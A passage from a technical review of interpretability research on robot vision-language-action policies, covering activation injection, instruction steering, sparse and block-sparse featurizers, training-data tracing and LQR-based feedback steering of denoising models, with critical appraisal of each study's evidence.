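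This risk is hard to manage because an edit slightly stronger than a safe one can cause collapse. Action chunks add to the danger. The real robot carried out 50 steps at 30 steps per second before it requested a new chunk, so it would follow a bad plan for about 1.7 seconds before the policy used another camera image.

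## Replaying the activations of one task in the scene of another

Switching off a single feature can make a rollout fail without revealing what the feature represents. Grant and colleagues made a much larger edit, recording a policy's activations throughout a successful rollout and then writing them into the same policy while it worked on a different task in a different scene. If the arm still does the recorded task, those activations must contain enough information to specify it.

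The paper first appeared in March 2026. The November 2026 version covers five VLAs and ACT, a small policy that takes no language input, in more than 420,000 rollouts, nearly all simulated.

### Activation injection and the override rate

Activation injection extends activation patching to a whole episode. Each time the policy plans a new action chunk, the researchers replace the outputs of chosen layers with those layers' outputs from the same point in the recorded rollout. The camera images and the instruction still come from the current task. For π0.5 they mainly used the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, numbered 16 and 17.

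The current task nearly always failed. To find out whether the arm was following the recorded task instead, Grant and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between its commands and those from an ordinary rollout of each task. An episode counts as an override if the similarity to the recorded task is more than 0.05 higher than the similarity to the current task. If the two are within 0.05 of each other, the episode is a tie, and the headline rates leave it out. All rates in the table are percentages.

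| Policy | Episodes | Success on the current task | Override rate, ties excluded | Override rate, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 52.8 |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 6.7 |

Only the π0.5 figure is straightforward. For X-VLA and GR00T, the last column also uses fewer episodes and measures the gripper's motion instead of the commands. Measured by commands with ties included, X-VLA's rate is 39.5%. If the 99.8% uses the same measure, at least 60% of the episodes were ties and the 99.8% describes only the rest. For GR00T, ties are only 5.6% of episodes, so the drop from 57.0% to 6.7% comes mostly from the change of measure. GR00T's gripper motion usually stayed closer to the current task, although GR00T never completed that task.

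SmolVLA's override rate of 52.1% averages two experiments. Injecting into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting into its backbone gave 25.6%. ACT was meant as a control, but injection at the chosen point did not change its actions, so the test provides no evidence about replay.

### Random directions, weaker doses and shuffled steps

The override might occur because any strong disturbance pushes a policy into the closest familiar movement. To test this, Grant and colleagues replaced the same π0.5 activations with random vectors of equal length. Over 200 rollouts, with no margin for ties, 45.5% of episodes were closer to the recorded task, which is about chance level. The random vectors were at least as far from the policy's normal activations as the injected ones, so unfamiliar activations alone don't produce the override.

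Grant and colleagues also blended the recorded activations with the live ones, using 35 rollouts from seven pairs of tasks at each blending strength. With a quarter of the recorded activation, only 4 rollouts followed the recorded task, but success on the current task fell from 34 of 35 to 19. With half, 34 rollouts followed the recorded task. They conclude that injection biases the movement by degrees and doesn't switch on a complete program.

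Shuffling the recorded steps only lowered π0.5's override rate from 100% to 87% on one fine-tuned version and to between 70% and 83% on three others. A policy that receives the steps of a task in random order can't carry out the task, so a high override rate must partly reflect a general pull toward the recorded movements.

A stricter test compares whole paths using dynamic time warping, which measures how similar two paths are in shape while allowing for differences in speed. By this measure, 90.7% of injected π0.5 episodes on LIBERO-Goal were closer to the recorded task, but only 45.8% were on LIBERO-Long, where the command-based rate was 95.8%. Grant and colleagues attribute the gap to injection cutting the long rollouts short. The LIBERO-Long figure comes from 24 episodes.

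### A real arm and a moved object

The team then fine-tuned π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm, using 335 demonstrations of seven tabletop tasks. When the instruction asked the arm to stack two blocks, they injected activations from the task of putting a plush toy in a bowl, and vice versa.

| Condition | Block task replayed during toy task | Toy task replayed during block task |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
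| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random vectors of equal length | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The numbers are counts of rollouts in which the arm did the recorded task. In the eight failures with the toy, the arm first reached for it and changed course only after failing to grasp it.

Next, they moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 cm before injecting the recorded activations. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the object's recorded position and closed its gripper on nothing. Without injection, it went to the object's new position. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order.

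### Stored coordinates or playback

Grant and colleagues conclude that the expert's activations hold "coordinate-bound motor programs", meaning movements tied to places in the workspace, and not an abstract representation of the task. They acknowledge that the coordinates could be relative to the scene instead of the workspace. They could have tested this by shifting the entire simulated world.

Their appendix points to a simpler explanation for the moved-object result. Layer 17 is the last layer of the expert, and its output determines the velocity at each refinement step. If the recorded activations replace that output at every step, the velocities are also the recorded ones, whatever the cameras show. The result is

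new action = recorded action + (new noise − recorded noise)

Suppose the recorded run started from noise of −0.4 and ended at an action of 0.6, so its velocities added 1.0. A replay that starts from noise of 0.1 ends at 1.1, because the replayed velocities still add 1.0. A replay that starts from −0.4 ends at exactly 0.6. Grant and colleagues confirmed in simulation that a replay with the recorded noise reproduces the recorded action exactly. With fresh noise, the errors in two draws were 2.18 and 3.73, for an action of length 1.03. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* lists a single forward pass per output among the properties that language-model tools rely on, and this error arises because π0.5 lacks that property.

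On the UR10e, the team reused the recorded noise, so the arm was in effect playing back recorded commands. The policy had no way to use a moved object's new position, so the arm would go to the recorded spot and miss the object whatever its activations represented. The 50 of 50 result therefore can't show whether the activations store coordinates or a concept of the task.

Grant and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on 10%, 30% and 100% of the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, and the override rate was 54 of 54 each time. They conclude that more demonstrations don't weaken the binding to coordinates, but here too, replacing the last layer's output would give a similar result for almost any policy.

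A better test would leave the later layers free to use the current images. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, came closer to this by injecting into the backbone. π0.5's expert reads the backbone through stored vectors called keys and values. At every planning step, the researchers replaced these with those computed from another task's first camera images and instruction. The arm ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 rollouts, compared with none of 200 controls. A similar edit to GR00T N1.7 gave 121 of 200. Neither policy completed the injected task, which is unsurprising because the edit also cut off the live view of the scene.

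### Selecting by place and tracking by sight

Without injected activations, π0.5 adjusts its movements to the scene instead of repeating a fixed trajectory. When Chen and colleagues moved the target object by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 rollouts. They then put a different object in the target's usual place and moved that object by 10 cm, with the instruction unchanged. In all nine rollouts, the arm reached for this object instead of the one named in the instruction and followed it to its new position. In these scenes, π0.5 seems to choose the object by its approximate place and then track it by sight.

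Chen and colleagues also labelled 381 rollouts in which they changed the instruction or the scene. π0.5 repeated a familiar behaviour in 69% of them, and did what the change required, or came close, in 27%. On LIBERO-Goal, changing the instruction often made the policy perform another task from the training data. The researchers conclude that the instruction selects a family of demonstrated movements, which the policy then adjusts using visual input.

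They trace this to the demonstrations, where each instruction nearly always appears with one layout. A policy can fit such data without learning how the action depends on the scene. On a real UR5e arm, a policy trained on 400 demonstrations in one layout succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. Spreading 400 demonstrations over four layouts raised this to 30 of 40, and putting matched pairs of layouts in the same training update raised it to 35. Variety in the data evidently matters for this kind of binding, even if the number of demonstrations alone does not.

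### Goals in the backbone and movements in the expert

Grant and colleagues propose that the backbone selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. In SmolVLA, injecting another task's activations into the expert made the arm reach for the wrong place, while injecting them into the backbone usually made it stall until time ran out. Probes also recovered more about the physical state from SmolVLA's expert than from its backbone. In π0.5, a classifier identified the task with up to 76.4% accuracy from the backbone and 66.4% from the expert.

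The injection results are weaker evidence for this split than they seem. The expert is closer to the output, so replacing its activations should affect movement more even if both parts contained the same information. The π0.5 result from Chen and colleagues also doesn't fit a clean split, since changing only the expert's input from the backbone sent the arm towards a different object.

The best evidence that the backbone carries the goal comes from an experiment in which Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with filler words of the same length, so that the prompt no longer specified which of several possible tasks in the scene to do. They then added back the difference between the backbone's activations under the true instruction and under the filler. For π0.5 they added the same direction at every position in the instruction, and for the other policies they used a separate vector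 for each position. The table shows how often the robot completed the task in the original instruction.

| Policy | Filler only | True instruction | Filler plus edit | Filler plus random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 12 of 150 | 139 of 150 | 113 of 150 | 6 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 0 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 0 of 150 |
| X-VLA | 2 of 90 | 86 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 3 of 90 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 3 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 93 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
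| OpenVLA-OFT | 6 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 6 of 30 |

An edit from the wrong task did no better than a random one. In π0.5 the edit worked at layers 2 and 5 but not at 9 or 13, so the backbone seems to process the instruction early. A single direction was enough for π0.5 but failed in all 150 rollouts on SmolVLA, so the form of the signal differs between policies.

Unlike the replay, this edit leaves the camera images live, so the policy still has to find the object. But the researchers computed the edit from rollouts of the same task in the same scene, so it restores a goal the policy can already pursue there. The result doesn't show that the goal would transfer to a new layout or that the edit could overcome a conflicting instruction.

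### Averaging over action positions

π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT fail almost every rollout when one averaged sparse autoencoder reconstruction replaces the activations at all action positions, whereas X-VLA does better with averaging than without it. For π0.5, the failure doesn't depend on one choice of sparsity. Across 16 combinations of layer, task suite and number of active features, separate reconstructions succeeded in 65.4% of rollouts and averaged ones in 2.7%.

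How the researchers write the reconstruction back into the network matters as much as the averaging. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 at a step where the gripper should stay open and −1 at a step where it should close. The average is 0, and the autoencoder reconstructs it as 0.05. If the researchers replace both original values with 0.05, the number becomes the same at both steps. If they instead add the 0.05 error to each original value, they get 1.05 and −0.95, which preserves the difference between the steps.

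Adding the change to the original activation raised success with averaged autoencoders from 0% to 73.3% on OpenVLA-OFT, from 2.0% to 82.0% on GR00T and from 3.3% to 100% on X-VLA, each in one matched test. Much of the collapse therefore comes from overwriting the positions. Grant and colleagues report no such test for π0.5. This method is sensible for editing a feature, but it preserves almost everything the autoencoder missed, so a high success rate no longer shows that the autoencoder captured what the policy needs.

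Whether to average over positions or reconstruct each one separately also depends on which signal the researcher wants to keep. X-VLA worked better with averaged reconstructions of its action layers, but averaging in its language encoder removed the instruction. X-VLA completed the task in 54 of 90 rollouts when the missing-instruction edit was applied through an autoencoder that handled positions separately, and in 2 of 90 when the autoencoder averaged them.

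### Reading the prompt without following it

Probes can recover information that a policy doesn't use, but Grant and colleagues' account of language shows how hard it is to establish that information goes unused. In an early workshop abstract, they reported that a probe on π0.5 distinguished types of prompt with 99.3% accuracy, but that the policy performed as well with an empty prompt as with the correct one. They concluded that the language pathway is "read but not used".

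The November version gives a different picture of π0.5's behaviour, from 500 rollouts per condition:

| Suite | Success, correct prompt | Success, empty prompt |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Object | 91.0% | 31.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 91.0% | 55.0% |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.4% | 56.6% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 92.6% | 5.8% |

π0.5 clearly depends on having an instruction. It is much less sensitive to what the instruction means. Told not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 rollouts. Changing the name of the object in the prompt had no significant effect on where the arm ended up.

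Across the policies, the prompt mattered most when the scene allowed several tasks. Without the prompt, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of rollouts on LIBERO-Object but only 12% on LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. SmolVLA was an exception, with its success on LIBERO-Object falling from 89.2% to zero.

The probe result is also less informative than its accuracy suggests. The probe classified prompts by category, and telling an empty prompt from a full sentence doesn't require understanding the sentence.

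Grant and colleagues also found that injecting the backbone's activations from a normal rollout into one with an empty prompt restored 62% to 88% of the lost success. The recorded activations come from a run with the correct instruction, so the injection may just put the instruction back, though they had earlier presented this kind of recovery as evidence that vision dominates language.

### Targets that the policy encodes and does not pick up

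Jiang, Cao and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Encoded but Not in Control* (October 2026). In each scene, they changed only the object named in the instruction, for example from ketchup to milk, with both in reach. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models. The table shows the percentage of rollouts in which the arm went for each object.

| Policy and setting | Object now requested | Object usually requested in that scene |
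|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-Object | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM, LIBERO-Object | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA, LIBERO-Object | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2 | 94.2 |

Linear probes on the two VLAs nevertheless identified the requested object almost perfectly before and after fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a gap between representation and control.

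The behavioural evidence for this result is strong, but the probe evidence is weaker because the probes read the average activation over the instruction's tokens, which include the name of the object. High accuracy shows that fine-tuning didn't erase the word, but not that the word reached the part of the network that chooses the action. The probes also had only 60 combinations of scene and object in simulation and 36 on the real robot. Chen and colleagues used a readout closer to the action. They took 45 rollouts in which a changed instruction had led π0.5 to perform the wrong familiar task, and compared what the expert reads from the backbone with what it would read for each of the ten tasks. In 34 of the 45, the closest match was the task the robot performed. Comparing only the wording of the instructions identified that task in 22.

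Jiang and colleagues looked for the reason in the policy's attention and in its instruction activations. Instruction tokens supplied 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's actions on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot, by a measure based on attention. These shares don't directly measure influence, and a quarter is not obviously small for one sentence alongside two camera images. The researchers also split the instruction activations into 12 shared components and compared them before and after fine-tuning. In every layer they analysed from the second onwards, all 12 came to depend more on the scene and less on the requested object. This is consistent with the policy having learned to identify tasks by their scenes, but they note that it doesn't establish a cause.

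Words in an instruction can also have large effects on a policy's output while barely changing its activations. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports this for direction words in GR00T N1.7, so a researcher who looked only for large changes in activations would miss these words' effects. The effect sizes come from attribution patching, a fast, gradient-based estimate of activation patching. The estimate closely matched real patching on GR00T N1.7 but not on π0.5, especially in the early layers, where Grant and colleagues found that their instruction edit worked.

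## Features that need several dimensions instead of one direction

The sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and steering vectors described so far give each concept one direction in activation space. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun illustrate the limits of this with a tree, which can be a sapling or a redwood and can have green or red leaves. One direction can represent how strongly "tree" is present, but not the tree's size and season as well. The same problem arises for positions and angles in a robot policy.

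A block-sparse featurizer is an SAE that learns small groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. In *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models*, Swann, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained them on three VLAs: MolmoAct2, π0.5 and MolmoBot (itself trained entirely in simulation).

### The shapes of position, angle and gripper opening

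The gripper's position consists of three independent numbers, so one direction cannot represent it. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measured how many directions MolmoBot uses for it. The researchers moved the simulated arm to known places and fitted linear probes limited to different numbers of directions. R² rose until the probes had three directions, then levelled off at 0.92. Straight movements of the gripper also produced nearly straight paths in this three-dimensional space, so the representation is flat rather than curved.

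MolmoBot represents the distance from the gripper to the target, a single number, along two almost perpendicular directions, one for distances below 15 cm and one for 15 to 70 cm. As the arm approaches the target, the activations move along one direction and then the other, in an L-shaped path. When the researchers erased 32 directions that carried the far distances, R² for far distances fell from 0.84 to near zero, while R² for near distances stayed at 0.71. They suggest that one direction isn't precise enough for both the approach and the grasp.

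*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) argues that some features can't be reduced to single directions. It finds that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and shows that two models use these circles for calendar arithmetic. In MolmoBot's action expert, the wrist's roll angle traces an open arc instead of a circle. The roll joint stops at 172.8° either way, and the action expert receives the angle as a plain number that never wraps. The two ends of the arc are far apart in activation space, although the wrist poses there differ by only 14°. The backbone works from images, and its activations do return to their starting point after a full turn.

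Whether gripper opening is represented along one direction or several depends on the part of the network. To find out how the action expert controls the gripper, the researchers searched for edits that flip the open-or-close command without changing the arm joints. About 70% of the variance among those edits lay along one direction. In the backbone of MolmoAct2, however, Swann and colleagues found a block whose activations form an X, varying with both how far the gripper is open and which side of it the image patch shows.

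These shapes largely reappear when π0.5 and MolmoAct2 process real DROID recordings, though less clearly. Probes for the wrist angle scored only 0.52 to 0.69 across the three models, and the main direction for the gripper command accounted for 31% to 59% of the variance.

### One angle as eight features or one block

Suppose a network represents an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle. An SAE with one active feature at a time can cover the circle with eight directions, 45° apart. At 20° the activation is (0.94, 0.34). The feature for 0° is the closest, so the SAE gives it the value 0.94 and reconstructs (0.94, 0). At 30° the feature for 45° is closest, so it activates instead. A researcher who inspects the SAE finds eight features, each active over a 45° slice, and none that represents the angle itself.

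A block with two directions stores both numbers, (0.94, 0.34). The length of this pair, 1, gives the strength of the concept, and its direction gives the angle, 20°. At half the strength, the pair would be (0.47, 0.17), with length 0.5 and the same angle.

Steering along a single direction can move an activation off the circle. If the activation is at 90°, or (0, 1), adding 2 along the feature for 0° gives (2, 1), which has an angle of 27° and a length of 2.24. The network never produces this point. With the block, a researcher can rotate (0, 1) to (1, 0), which stays on the circle.

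In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) argue that steering with single SAE features is often brittle because SAEs can split a curve, such as a circle, into slices. This could also explain why SAEs trained from different random seeds learn different features, as Jin and colleagues found with π0.5, since eight slices that start at 0° work no better than eight that start at 10°. An SAE can also reconstruct a circle without slicing it, using four directions (right, up, left and down) with up to two active at each point. Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs mostly fall between these two approaches, with several overlapping features sharing each part of a curve. Their evidence comes from language models and synthetic data.

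Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) introduced block-sparse featurizers for vision models in *Structuring Sparsity*. They first tested them on synthetic data, where each activation was a sum of known shapes such as lines, circles and spheres. The best-matching block reconstructed its shape with an average R² of 0.93 to 0.97, compared with 0.53 for the best-matching SAE feature. This score favours blocks, since no single direction can reconstruct a circle. Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) ran a similar test in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* and also grouped SAE features after training, which raised their score from 0.36 to as much as 0.65, still below the 0.77 for blocks.

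### How the featurizer selects blocks

For an activation x, the encoder computes a short list of numbers for each block g, and the selection rule keeps or drops the whole list:

a_g = E_g x + b_g

z_g = a_g if ‖a_g‖ is among the k largest lengths, otherwise 0

x̂ = D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_G z_G

E_g, b_g and D_g are learned, and the columns of D_g are the directions in block g. Suppose k is 1 and two blocks have the values (0.6, 0.8) and (0.9, 0). Their lengths are 1.0 and 0.9, so the rule keeps both numbers of the first block, even though the largest single number, 0.9, is in the second block.

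Swann and colleagues used blocks of three directions, with an average of 21 blocks active per token. For comparison, they trained an SAE of the same design with single directions instead of blocks, 63 of them active. Both use an average of 63 numbers per token and are otherwise trained the same way, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of grouping.

Grouping features into blocks also shortens the code. Identifying which 21 of 1,000 blocks are active takes about 144 bits, while identifying which 63 of 3,000 features are active takes about 437. Fel and colleagues measured the full description length on the vision model DINOv3, including the numbers inside each block and the remaining error. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions. When they allowed 16 directions per block, the average block used about three.

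### Weighting errors by their effect on the action

Squared reconstruction error treats every direction alike, which may be why some accurate SAEs for OpenVLA still stopped the robot completing any task. For MolmoAct2, Swann and colleagues therefore trained a second set of featurizers with a different loss. At each activation they computed the gradient of the log-probability of the policy's own action tokens. If e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error and h is this gradient, h · e estimates how much the error changes that log-probability. Their loss is the average of

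eᵀ(F/λ + 0.25 I)e

where F is the average of hhᵀ, λ is the mean of its eigenvalues, and I is the identity matrix. The term with F penalises errors that change the action, which makes it an example of Fisher weighting. The term with I keeps a fifth of the total weight on ordinary squared error, so that directions with no effect on the action are not ignored.

For instance, suppose F/λ is 1.9 for the first of two directions and 0.1 for the second. An error of 0.3 along either direction has a squared size of 0.09. The weighted loss is 0.19 for the first and 0.03 for the second, so training penalizes the featurizer about six times as much for the error along the first.

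### A larger corpus without averaging

The March study by Swann and colleagues averaged activations over tokens, which gave it 567,088 activations for DROID and 273,465 for LIBERO. The October study keeps every image, text and state token separate, which avoids the losses from averaging that Grant and colleagues measured. It has about 52 million activations (the appendix gives approximately 50 million for each model and layer), roughly 90 times as many as the March study's DROID set.

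The increase in variety is smaller than you would expect from that figure. The backbone of π0.5 processes 256 tokens per camera image. If each time step has two or three images and every token is kept, 52 million activations would cover only about 70,000 to 100,000 time steps, fewer than in March. The new featurizers can separate what is happening in different parts of an image, but they were not necessarily trained on more moments of robot behaviour.

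The blocks often span related things. One in π0.5 is active on containers, in the camera images and in the words of the instruction. Different kinds of container occupy different regions of that block. Another block varies with the gripper's x, y and z coordinates over an episode, although π0.5 receives joint angles rather than those coordinates. A block in MolmoBot varies with the position of the camera relative to the robot. These are selected examples. For the X-shaped gripper block, two SAE features divide the same activations neatly, one for each side of the gripper, so a researcher with the SAE would have missed little.

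### Redirecting a predicted movement

To test whether the policy uses such features, Swann and colleagues placed two objects in front of MolmoAct2, for example a banana and an apple, and asked for the banana. Activation patching had located three places where replacing the activations made the policy move to the apple instead. At each place, they searched for a small set of features they could edit to redirect the policy in the same way. They added features one at a time until they reached at least 75% of the patching effect, then removed any that weren't needed.

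This was an open-loop test. It compared the end point of the predicted action chunk under the edit with the end point under full patching:

recovery = 100 × (s · p) / ‖p‖²

where s is the shift from the feature edit and p is the shift from patching. If patching moves the end point by (10, 0) cm and the edit moves it by (8, 3) cm, recovery is 80%. The 3 cm sideways doesn't count, so a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate movement. The test used 52 scenes, and the researchers scored each set of features under conditions they had not used to find it, such as a mirrored layout or a new pair of objects.

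| What the edit changes | Where | Features needed | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object the instruction names | The noun, layer 3 | Fewer blocks than SAE features | Slightly higher for blocks |
| Where the objects appear | 63 image tokens, layer 7 | 16–20 blocks, 36 SAE features | 84.6% for blocks, 97.3% for the SAE |
| Where the arm should go | The token from which the policy reads out the action, layer 23 | One block, one SAE feature | 99.7% for the block, similar for the SAE |

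SAE features clearly transferred better than blocks for the visual edit. The SAE edits 36 directions, while the 16 to 20 blocks edit 48 to 60 because each block has three. Weighting by effect on the action was the only setting that failed on any scene, although it might have been expected to help most with steering. With that weighting, the search for features that redirect the noun succeeded on 50 of 52 scenes.

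With either method, a single fixed vector at one token was enough to edit the arm's target position. The linear representation hypothesis predicts that this kind of edit should work.

### Sixty closed-loop trials

Swann and colleagues chose the noun edit for a closed-loop test because it is the only edit that doesn't depend on the current images. They told the robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, and applied a fixed edit throughout the episode to redirect the robot to another object. They ran ten trials in each direction for each of three object pairs, with the objects and basket in random positions. The table shows success rates in percent.

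| Objects | SAE: chose the new target | SAE: put it in the basket | Blocks: chose the new target | Blocks: put it in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and banana | 90 | 75 | 100 | 90 |
| Bowl and cable | 100 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Mouse and towel | 75 | 65 | 100 | 90 |
| All 60 trials | 88.3 | 75.0 | 100 | 93.3 |

The difference in completed tasks, 56 against 45 out of 60, is probably not due to chance (p ≈ 0.01, Fisher's exact test). Blocks did better in all six redirections, although four of the 11 extra successes came from redirecting from the towel to the mouse.

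It is less clear that the advantage comes from matching the concept's geometry. The block edits used about seven directions on average (2.3 blocks), while the SAE edits used 2.5 directions. More directions capture more of the difference between "towel" and "mouse", whatever its shape. Comparing the block edits with edits that use seven SAE features, or blocks of randomly grouped SAE features, would separate the two explanations.

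The edit replaces part of the noun's activation with the value from the other instruction, so it is close to changing the word in the prompt, unlike a command that competes with the instruction. Rewriting the prompt would be simpler in practice, but the edit is useful for diagnosis. It shows that a handful of features near the start of the network hold enough of the object's identity to send the arm to a different place, wherever the object is. In this test MolmoAct2 evidently acted on the noun, which the policies that Jiang and colleagues tested mostly did not.

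### Tracing failure recovery to training data

The same study used a block to find the demonstrations that teach a behaviour. Block 1515, at layer 9 of π0.5, is active when the robot recovers from a failed grasp. The researchers identified it from a few of their own rollouts, where it was active in 56 of 81 recovery time steps and in none of 25 successful grasps. They then searched all of DROID for runs of at least two frames in which the block was strongly active. The search flagged 4,866 of 74,604 episodes (6.5%), usually for about a second.

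To test whether these moments teach recovery, they retrained π0.5 on DROID from its base version and left out the loss for any action chunk that overlapped a flagged moment. This removed 1.38% of the action tokens from the training signal. They did not change the camera images or edit the finished policy's activations.

The researchers then closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. They compared the block with four other ways of choosing the same number of frames: at random, by a difference-of-means direction, by similarity to the labelled recovery steps (nearest neighbours), and by influence functions, which estimate how much each training frame affects a given output.

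| Frames removed from the loss | Time to reopen (s) | Success on an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 90% |
| Random | 4.34 | 100% |
| Difference of means | 5.01 | 65% |
| Nearest neighbours | 3.45 | 100% |
| Influence functions | 5.74 | 100% |
| Block 1515 | 12.93 | 100% |

The version of the paper dated 14 October 2026 gives two sizes for this effect. The table shows a rise from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds, about fourfold, with 15 trials per method. The text gives a rise from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds, more than sevenfold, with five trials. The text may describe an earlier, smaller set of trials, in which case the table is the better estimate. In both sets of figures, the block had a larger effect than every alternative.

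The masking delayed the behaviour but did not remove it, as the robot still reopened its gripper after 13 seconds on average. The abstract nonetheless describes the masking as sufficient to remove the behaviour. Masking the block added 9.8 seconds, while random masking added only 1.2. Each method was trained only once, with the same random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

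The experiment doesn't show that selecting the frames required a block. The activations of block 1515 form a cone that several SAE features divide between them, and the researchers didn't test whether one of those features, or all of them together, would have selected the same frames. The two baselines that use activations directly, difference of means and nearest neighbours, worked from averages over tokens, so they lost detail that the block could use. Still, an interpretable feature found in a few rollouts located the relevant moments in a dataset of about 75,000 episodes, and removing those moments changed the targeted behaviour without harming the ordinary task.

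### What the linear hypothesis keeps

A block-sparse featurizer is still a linear model of activations, because it adds up contributions that each lie in a flat space of a few dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues treat the linear representation hypothesis as the special case in which each of those spaces is a single line. The robot evidence contradicts the claim that every concept is one line with a strength along it. Concepts can still be added together and read with linear probes, and for some quantities, such as the gripper command and the arm's target position, one direction is mostly enough.

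A block with three directions is also weak evidence that the concept inside it has three dimensions. Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that had merged up to three unrelated linear features. They also found one curved feature split between two blocks, even when there were as many blocks as features. In real vision models, they report, most features were spread over several blocks. They changed the selection rule so that overlapping blocks compete, which raised the share of well-recovered shapes in synthetic data from 77% to 90%. Chang and Krutsylo (2026), in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, instead used outlines of labelled objects to start and guide the training of each block. AI reviewers judged the strongest responses of these blocks to share a specific meaning in 93.4% of comparisons, against 67.9% for ordinary blocks trained with the same object labels. This test used a vision model,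 and robot recordings rarely come with outlined objects.

Knowing the shape of a concept's representation isn't enough to predict what an edit will do. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* describes a small network trained to map the open arc for MolmoBot's wrist onto an exact circle, which allows the represented angle to turn by any amount without leaving the curve. Rotating the angle by 20° or 40° in either direction made the arm turn the opposite way. For every degree of the edit, the arm turned about a third of a degree, or 1.0 to 1.3 degrees when the edit was held at every step.

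The researchers explain this reversal as the policy correcting for a changed estimate of the wrist's angle. Jeong and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal with probes of a mug's present height. The edits to the gripper, which the researchers derived from the action output, did change the command as intended. An edit therefore has to match an activation's role as well as its shape, because the same rotation has opposite effects when applied to an estimate of the wrist's angle and to a command to turn it.

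## Steering policies that produce actions by denoising

In a policy that refines its actions from noise, the effect of an edit also depends on the denoising step at which it occurs.

### Choosing a denoising step

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) record 1,800 activation vectors for each action chunk that π0.5 plans, one for each combination of 18 layers, ten denoising steps and ten positions in the chunk. Testing an edit to each vector in closed loop would take far too many rollouts.

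The effect of an edit depends on the denoising step at which it is applied. Suppose the only sensible action is 0.6 and the network always moves its draft toward that value over ten steps. Adding 0.5 to the velocity at the first step shifts the draft by 0.05, but the nine later steps bring it back to 0.6. The same edit at the last step leaves the action at 0.65. If the arm could sensibly go left or right, an early edit might determine which way it goes, while an edit at the last step would come too late to do so.

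Policies that produce actions by denoising have no output vocabulary for naming directions, so researchers define directions by contrast, for example between runs with clean and corrupted camera images or between successful and failed rollouts.

### Feedback control in a world-action model

Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) made the most elaborate attempt, in *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*. They mainly studied Cosmos-Policy, a world-action model that denoises a chunk of actions together with predictions of the robot's future state and camera images. It has 28 transformer blocks and uses five denoising steps. The researchers wanted the policy to keep working when they turned the camera, changed the gripper's starting position or added random noise to the images.

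For the camera and the image noise, they ran the model on matched clean and disturbed observations of the same scene and subtracted the activations. For the gripper, they compared successful and failed rollouts that started from a changed gripper position. The policy often succeeds despite the change, so comparing normal with changed starts would have steered it away from some successful behaviour.

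To reduce the size of the problem, they then used singular value decomposition to find the 64 directions that best capture the differences between paired activations for each block and denoising step. Projecting an activation onto these directions gives 64 numbers, z. Most of the variation among the camera differences lies in the first few directions.

They then modelled how a small change passes from one block to the next. If δz is the deviation from a target and u is an edit to a block's output, the model is

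δz(next block) ≈ A·δz + B·u

A and B come from the derivatives of the block, restricted to the 64 directions. When the researchers added small random changes to the activations, the model closely predicted the direction and size of the result. The matrices were similar across inputs, so those computed on one task could be used for others.

With a linear model, the best edits can be computed with the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard tool of control engineering. LQR minimises a weighted sum, over all the blocks, of the squared deviation from the target and the squared size of the edit. The solution is u = −K·δz, where the gain matrix K depends only on A, B and the weights. Hong and colleagues' method, WA-LQR, can therefore compute the gains in advance, and while the robot moves it only needs to measure the deviation and multiply it by the gain.

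When the activation is a single number and there is one block, with A = B = 1 and equal weights on the remaining deviation and the edit, the best edit is half the deviation, in the opposite direction. If the activation is 0.4 below the target, the edit adds 0.2, and if it is on target, the edit adds nothing. Buurmeijer and colleagues' controller also adjusts its edit to the reading, but it corrects one layer at a time, whereas the LQR gains account for the later blocks.

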